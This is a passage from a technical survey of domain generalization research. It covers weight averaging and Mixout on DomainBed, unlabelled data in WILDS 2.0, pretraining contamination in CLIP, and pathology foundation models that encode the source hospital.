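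Both approaches require training many networks. In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) try to get the same gain by training only one. At every training step, they reset a random 80% of the convolutional filters in a ResNet-50 to their pretrained values and update only the rest. The selection changes each time, so every filter eventually gets trained. The final network uses the average over all possible selections, which makes it resemble an ensemble of many partly trained networks. Because the reset filters need no gradients, a run takes about 27% less computation than ERM.

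These are average accuracies over DomainBed's five datasets without digits, with ResNet-50:

| Method | Accuracy | ERM in the same paper | Networks trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 63.3% | 1 |
| Ensemble of averages | 68.0% | about 64% | several |
| Ordinary ensemble | 68.8% | 67.8% | 18 |
| DiWA | 69.0% | 67.8% | 18 |
| High-rate Mixout | 69.1% | 67.8% | 1 |

SWAD's lead of 3.6 points is much larger than CORAL's in DomainBed. Adding CORAL to SWAD gains only another 0.4.

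But the third column changes how these leads look. Cha and colleagues compare SWAD with the scores in DomainBed's published version. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained ERM to 67.8%, higher than SWAD's score, without any averaging and with DomainBed's default number of training steps. DiWA scores 1.2 points higher than this stronger ERM but uses 18 times the training computation. On Office-Home, a moving average of the stronger ERM's weights adds 1.1 points, whereas SWAD led the published ERM by 4.1. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from other differences in training. CORAL, at 67.3%, scores slightly below the stronger ERM.

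ERM++, a baseline from 2023, takes this idea further. It keeps ERM's objective and improves other training choices, including the length of training, the starting weights and weight averaging. Weight averaging belongs in such a baseline because it uses no domain labels and assumes nothing about what the domains share.

High-rate Mixout's lead over ERM comes almost entirely from Terra Incognita, where it scores 58.4% and ERM 52.6%. On the other four datasets, its average lead is 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for DiWA and 0.9 for the ordinary ensemble. With a small vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, its gain is a bit more than half of DiWA's. It improves on ERM and takes little compute, but the evidence that it can replace 18 networks comes from one noisy dataset.

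### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* describes the 14.5 million unlabelled examples added in the WILDS 2.0 update. Two datasets received none: Py150, because the label is the next token and always comes with the code, and RxRx1, because unlabelled images are not usually available. Hospitals collect many slides, but few ever get tumour outlines. For Camelyon17, the update includes 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital.

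The paper compares ERM with three kinds of method that use such data:

- CORAL and DANN make the features of labelled and unlabelled images similar.
- In *self-training*, a network labels the unlabelled images itself and then learns from its own labels. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch revise these labels continually. Noisy Student first trains one network fully, then uses its labels to train the next on heavily altered images.
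- SwAV pretrains a network without labels by teaching it to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. ERM then trains it further on the labelled data. For text, the equivalent is to predict hidden words.

Every method except the first ERM row used augmentation on these three image datasets:

| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | PovertyMap, worse of urban and rural correlations |
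| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8% | 33.7% | 0.50 |
| ERM | 82.0% | 34.8% | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 0.36 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 33.7% | – |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 0.45 |

Only Camelyon17 and FMoW showed clear gains. On Camelyon17, augmentation without any unlabelled data accounts for 11.2 of the 20.6 points between the first row and the last. This augmentation includes random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining. SwAV adds another 9.4 points and reduces the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0. On FMoW, augmentation adds only 1.1 points and Noisy Student another 3.0. But Noisy Student and SwAV also depend on augmentation, because both learn from altered versions of the unlabelled images.

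These techniques failed most clearly on PovertyMap, where every method that used unlabelled satellite images of the test countries did worse than ERM, and augmentation made no difference. PovertyMap's images have seven colour channels and its labels are numbers instead of classes, and few of these techniques were designed for either. That doesn't fully explain the result, because SwAV doesn't use labels in pretraining.

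On text and molecules, where good augmentations are harder to find, no method clearly beat ERM. Poor implementation is unlikely to explain this, since all the methods tested except CORAL beat ERM in the same team's test of adaptation from photographs to sketches on DomainNet.

The images contain far more useful information than these methods extracted. Training ERM with the true labels for FMoW's extra images raised worst-region accuracy to 58.7%.

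Training on the test hospital's unlabelled patches is domain adaptation. Scores from this training show how much a hospital could gain by collecting slides before it uses a detector. They don't show whether a method beats ERM on unseen domains.

Qu and Xie tested whether such pretraining makes targeted augmentation unnecessary:

| Training | Camelyon17, test hospital | iWildCam, new cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
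| ERM | 65.2 | 30.4 |
| Pretraining without labels | 91.4 | 31.2 |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.1 |
| Both | 94.9 | 36.9 |

On Camelyon17, each adds about 25 points alone, but together they add only 30, so they seem to solve largely the same problem. On iWildCam, nearly all the gain comes from copy-paste.

Qu and Xie suggest that pretraining fails on iWildCam because the altered images it uses don't link the domains in the right way. They argue that two images should be easier to confuse if they differ only in class, or only in domain, than if they differ in both. They measured how often a classifier confused such pairs. On iWildCam, the rate was 7.1% for images that differed only in class and 7.6% for images that differed in both, so the condition fails by a small margin.

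A simpler explanation is that the Camelyon17 network was trained on unlabelled patches from the test hospital, while the iWildCam network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. In the WILDS 2.0 study, SwAV did train on unlabelled wildlife photos, but from 3,215 other cameras rather than the test cameras. It scored 29.0, compared with 32.2 for ERM. When ERM was given true labels for those same photos, it scored 44.0.

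## Pretrained models and test domains that are no longer unseen

In DomainBed, a domain counts as unseen if the benchmark's own training data contain none of its images. But most networks start from pretrained weights, and the pretraining data may have included similar images. A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly been trained on sketches and cartoons, even when sketches are the held-out domain in PACS. Pathology models are now trained on slides from many hospitals, so their training data may also include stain colours similar to those of a "new" hospital.

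*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In *sample contamination*, the pretraining data contain copies or near-copies of the test images, and deleting them solves the problem. In *domain contamination*, the data contain other images from the test domain, such as sketches of different animals, which remain after the copies are deleted.

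### What ImageNet pretraining contributes

DomainBed's standard ResNet-50 is pretrained on about 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs. VLCS and Terra Incognita consist entirely of photographs, and PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet each include a domain of them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy on a hidden domain comes from pretraining by training ERM in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, as DomainBed does. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so the benchmark's training domains don't change the features.

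| Test data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| VLCS, average | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Terra Incognita, average | 37.6% | 48.1% |

On Office-Home and the PACS photographs, the frozen features did at least as well as features trained on the benchmark. Linear probing fell further behind fine-tuning as the distance between a PACS domain and ImageNet grew, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. Yu and colleagues conclude that information about the test domains leaks in through the pretrained weights.

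Linear probing can also beat fine-tuning when the pretraining data doesn't include the test domain, because fine-tuning on a dataset as small as Office-Home can damage good features. Either way, a high score on Office-Home is weak evidence that a method learned something general from the training domains.

The leak matters most if it changes which method looks best. To test whether it does, Yu and colleagues compared ten methods, starting from three pretrained models. One was the usual ResNet-50, pretrained with ImageNet's labels. The others were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on images without labels. One of the methods, Fishr, makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains. These are some of the average accuracies over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, with each method's rank in brackets.

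| Method | ResNet-50, with labels | ResNet-50, without labels | Transformer, without labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |

RSC goes from slightly below ERM in the first column to 2.2 points above it in the second, and Fishr loses its small lead. The ranks in the last column mean little, because only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh. Some of the changes may also have causes other than pretraining. Most scores in the first column come from DomainBed's leaderboard or the methods' own papers, while Yu and colleagues ran the experiments for the other two columns with half as many hyperparameter trials. SWAD, however,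 leads ERM by at least two points in all three columns.

They also measured the leak from oracle selection, which chooses hyperparameters by test accuracy. They trained on three domains of a dataset and compared oracle selection with training-domain validation. One of the datasets, NICO++, shows objects in six settings such as grass and water. On one half of it, oracle selection gained 1.26 points when each test domain could have its own hyperparameters and 0.72 when three test domains had to share them. On the other half, the gain shrank from 0.49 to 0.10.

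Their recommended protocol therefore has two parts:

- Start from random weights or from weights pretrained without labels.
- Test every trained network on several hidden domains.

The second part requires datasets with more than four domains, so Yu and colleagues apply it only to DomainNet and NICO++ in their comparison. These are also their only datasets large enough for training from scratch. The first part may remove less leakage than it seems to. Pretraining without labels still uses ImageNet's photographs, and Yu and colleagues judge the leak by whether linear probing beats fine-tuning, but linear probing would also lose if the features were weak. With SimCLR, which pretrains without labels, linear probing reached only 11.8% on Office-Home.

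### CLIP on the DomainBed datasets

Most recent work starts from much larger models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with captions. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into vectors in the same space. Training makes an image's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a horse" for each class $c$ and encodes it as $t_c$. The prediction is the class with the most similar sentence:

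$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(f(x),\,t_c\big)$$

This is *zero-shot* classification, because it needs no training images from the benchmark.

*SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) compares zero-shot CLIP with fine-tuned versions. Its own method subtracts each training domain's average image vector, which should carry much of the domain's style, before comparing images with text. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one fixed text vector per class and trains the image encoder to place all images of that class close to it. All the CLIP results below use the ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

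| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ERM (July 2020) | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 96.2% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 33.4% | 57.5% | 70.2% |
| CLIP, ERM | 96.1% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 60.9% | 59.9% | 76.7% |
| CLIP, SHED | 97.6% | 85.4% | 87.7% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 79.4% |
| CLIP, Lyou and colleagues | 98.5% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 86.3% |

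CLIP beats DomainBed's ERM on four of the five datasets without using any of the benchmark's training images. On PACS, ordinary fine-tuning on three domains does not improve CLIP's accuracy on the fourth. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports that a larger version, ViT-L/14, reaches 98.5% on PACS and 88.8% on Office-Home without labels from the test domains.

Terra Incognita is the exception. Zero-shot CLIP does worse there than the ResNet-50, and fine-tuning on the other cameras adds 27.5 points. Training on web images seems to prepare models poorly for blurred night-time pictures of half-hidden animals. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports a similar result for iWildCam. With frozen features from SigLIP2, a more recent image-text model, macro F1 was 11.3 under the shift. Further training on wildlife images and their metadata raised this to 21.4, still below the 31.0 of the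 original WILDS baseline, which had the advantage of training the whole network with labels.

The 86.3% that Lyou and colleagues report is about seven points above any other result they list for this network. Their method also reaches 96.9% on PACS with a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, and 95.5% when random vectors replace the text vectors. A simpler variant, which uses a standard contrastive loss and random vectors that are updated during training, scores 93.7%. That variant is close to an ordinary classifier, yet it beats DomainBed's ERM by eight points with the same kind of network. Much of the gain on PACS therefore probably comes from how they train the network rather than from the text.

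Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of ImageNet consists of drawings, paintings and the like. If a network pretrained on ImageNet can reach 96.9% on PACS, then a high score there doesn't require having seen millions of drawings, though CLIP's high scores could still depend on having seen them.

### Training CLIP without drawings

The direct test is to retrain CLIP on data without the drawings. OpenAI's training data are private, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

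1. Remove near-duplicates, which leaves about 200 million images.
2. Label 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, *renditions* (such as sketches, paintings and clipart) or ambiguous.
3. Train classifiers to recognize natural images and renditions, and set their thresholds so that 98% of the images they accept are correct.
4. Collect the accepted images into two sets: 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
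5. Train CLIP from scratch on the natural images, and again on other sets of the same size.
6. Test each network zero-shot on natural images and on renditions, after removing test images that belong to the wrong group.

The rendition tests include every DomainNet domain except photographs, along with two rendition versions of ImageNet.

| Pretraining data, 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
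| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images in the training set with renditions more than doubles accuracy on renditions and lowers accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The relative loss from leaving out renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images alone is unlikely to eliminate it.

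An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed the web images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well, which they took as evidence against contamination. The new classifiers show that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images, more than 11 million, were renditions, so the filtering had removed sample contamination but not domain contamination.

The 17.8% is probably slightly too high as an estimate of what CLIP can do without renditions, because a 2% error rate among 57 million images could leave up to a million renditions in the "natural" set. On the other hand, these networks classified images without further training. In DomainBed, a network tested on sketches first trains on paintings and cartoons, which might recover some of the loss. The experiment shows that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends heavily on having trained on drawings, but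 it did not measure how a network pretrained without renditions would score on PACS.

### Images that CLIP already matches to their labels

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, kept the pretrained model fixed and divided the test images instead. They used an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, so they could search its training data. They found only a weak relation between CLIP's accuracy on test images and how closely those images matched ones in LAION. If CLIP succeeded by memorizing similar pictures, accuracy should have been highest on the images with a close match.

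A better predictor was how well the model had learned the image during pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine between each test image's vector and the vector for its correct label. They removed images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few above 0.4, which often had the class name written in the picture. They then split the rest into two groups at 0.21. Every method trained on the full training domains.

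| Model | All test images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CLIP, ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| CLIP, also trained on the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP and averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. It trails the network that also trained on the test domain by 6.3 points on well-matched images and by 18.7 points on poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly use what the model already learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalize.

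Terra Incognita inflates these gaps, but the pattern remains without it. CLIPood then trails by 0.4 points on well-matched images and 7.6 on poorly matched ones. Poorly matched images are also harder in general, since even the network that trained on the test domain scores 15 points lower on them. Objects in them tend to be small, such as a car in a photograph that mostly shows old buildings.

The split can't show whether similar images were in CLIP's pretraining data, although Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". They make no assumption about why CLIP matches some images to their labels. CLIP may have been trained on thousands of images of small cars and still match them poorly to their labels. Their result is therefore evidence that methods depend on pretraining, while the evidence that familiar domains are the reason comes from Mayilvahanan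 and colleagues.

Fine-tuning with ERM made CLIP six points worse than zero-shot in this table but 6.5 points better in Gan and Wei's. The two zero-shot models are about equally good, so the difference must come mostly from how the researchers fine-tuned them. CLIPood's lead over ERM is 12.6 points in one comparison and 1.9 in the other. Unsuitable settings can easily damage a strong pretrained model, so a careful ERM baseline is even more important than it was with ResNet-50.

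### A test on 33 other datasets

A third approach is to look for harder test data. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, first compared the standard domains using a network that estimates how far data is from familiar data. The domains within each benchmark clustered together, so by this measure a benchmark's hidden domain is usually close to its training domains. This may be another reason for the high scores.

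They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging two measures, one based on the images and one on the class names. The fine-tuned model did worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. On the most distant ones, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

However, the correlation was only −0.10 for the image measure alone and −0.61 for the class names alone. The difficulty in this test seems to come mostly from new classes, whereas DomainBed keeps the classes fixed and changes the style. This test is harder and perhaps closer to how people use CLIP, but it is less informative about new domains in the original sense.

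Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it so that a classifier could not distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, and they also trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Its average accuracy was 42.2% on DomainNet, compared with 51.3% for a model trained only on the captioned images, and 45.5% on the 33 other datasets, compared with 49.7%. The model still recognized 73.3% of DomainNet's photographs, so it had only partly forgotten the benchmark.

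When Son and colleagues fine-tuned this model on ImageNet, methods designed to preserve pretrained knowledge did badly on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions of ImageNet classes. CLIPood scored 45.8%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their own method, CLIP-DCA, reached 62.2%. It uses 4,096 generated images in 512 styles to teach the model to recognize style, and trains the classifier to ignore style. But in this comparison CLIP-DCA also trained on 595,000 captioned images. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same extra images reached 57.5%, which reduces CLIP-DCA's lead from 9.6 points to 4.7.

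### Pathology models on Camelyon17

Pathology has its own large pretrained models, such as Phikon, UNI and Virchow. They are trained without labels on tens of thousands of slides from many organs, laboratories and scanners. A developer usually freezes the model, runs each patch through it and fits a linear classifier to the resulting features.

On Camelyon17-WILDS, such a classifier belongs in the second leaderboard track, because the first requires training from scratch. The official ERM network was trained on only 30 slides and reached 70.3% at the test hospital. A pathology model has been trained on perhaps a thousand times as many slides, in a wide range of colours. If a classifier built on it scores higher, the reason could be better features for tumours, earlier training on similar stains, or both. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes it as an open question how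 much of the gap between hospitals a better representation closes by itself and how much requires a method that enforces invariance.

In Zamanitajeddin and colleagues' comparison, ERM's F1 score on the Camelyon17 patches was about 95 whether the model had been pretrained on tissue images or on ImageNet. The small patches have therefore become too easy a test to show what pretraining on tissue adds.

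In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), the general-purpose vision model DINOv3 was still much weaker than specialized pathology models on whole-slide tasks. One of these tasks was detecting tumours in CAMELYON17 after training on CAMELYON16. This only partly tests performance on new hospitals, because both of the centres in CAMELYON16 also supplied slides for CAMELYON17.

### Models that still encode the hospital

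A model can classify tumours well at a new hospital and still record which hospital a patch came from. To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their *robustness index* is a ratio of two counts, each summed over all patches:

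$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

An index below 1 means that patches from one centre resemble each other more than patches of one cancer type do. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, reached 1.2. The table also gives the accuracy of linear classifiers that predict the centre or the cancer type from the same features.

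| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for the centre | Accuracy for the cancer type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |

Each slide supplied ten patches, so a classifier might have recognized individual slides instead of centres. That can't explain the whole result, because recognizing the slide would reveal the cancer type just as reliably.

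The centre a patch comes from also affects the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong cancer type. If centres had no effect, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this into a public benchmark called PathoROB. It has 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres, and one of its three datasets comes from CAMELYON. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.46 and 0.88 on a revised index, and none was fully robust. Models with more pretraining data tended to score higher. Standardizing the stain colours and also correcting the features for centre effects did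 not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

This matters most when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of one institution supplying mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, so a classifier can use the stain as a shortcut.

For example, suppose 90% of hospital A's training patches contain tumour, and the tissue in one of its patches, judged without knowing the hospital, indicates a 30% chance of tumour. The odds from the tissue are 3 to 7, and the odds from the hospital are 9 to 1. Multiplying them gives 27 to 7, or a 79% chance, so the classifier predicts tumour. If hospital A later sends equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, that prediction is wrong for 70% of patches like this one. Predictions for clear cases don't change, because a 1% chance from the tissue alone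 rises only to about 8%.

Camelyon17-WILDS can't reveal this weakness, because each hospital has equal numbers of tumor and normal patches. A model could identify every hospital perfectly and still score well. When *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* added a correlation between hospital and label to Camelyon17, features learned without labels, as in pathology models, were more robust than those learned with labels. But the linear classifier on top can still learn the correlation, because it is trained on labels.

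Fine-tuning can reduce the hospital signal. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found gains for every model tested, with the largest on the CAMELYON data, and the scores levelled off near 0.9. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that UNI's second version, Virchow and a third model were fairly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. A hospital signal in the features therefore need not cause many errors, and the number depends on the labels used to train the classifier.

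### Solved tasks and lost measurements

For someone who needs to classify cartoons, it doesn't matter that CLIP was already trained on cartoons. Pretraining is an easy and legitimate way to prepare a model for a domain, and PACS is a solved task, with accuracy at 98.5%. But CLIP's success doesn't resolve Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's doubt about learning cartoons from photographs, because CLIP wasn't trained on photographs alone.

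Researchers can no longer learn much about methods from PACS either. Zero-shot CLIP, ERM and SHED score within 1.5 points of one another, and a network that Teterwak and colleagues trained on the test domain scored 97.2%, slightly below SHED. Even a much better method could score only slightly higher. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) also argues that these benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

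Terra Incognita remains unsolved and is not obviously contaminated. Zero-shot CLIP classifies only a third of its images correctly, and the best result in the CLIP table, 75.1%, is well below the 92.4% of the network that also trained on the test location. A gain there is better evidence that a method can apply what it learned from some cameras to another. But the scores are noisy, so Yu and colleagues left the dataset out of their new comparison.

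For the other datasets, the meaning of a score depends on what was in the pretraining data. Researchers can check this for LAION or ImageNet, but not for OpenAI's CLIP. Lyou and colleagues, whose highest scores come from CLIP, acknowledge that leakage currently obscures how much of the gain is real generalization. Camelyon17-WILDS raises a milder version of the problem. A model trained on slides from hundreds of other laboratories, but none from the test hospital, has still never seen that hospital, though it has seen most of the ways in which hospitals differ. A developer would want that exposure, but the first leaderboard track was meant to test whether a method could work without it.
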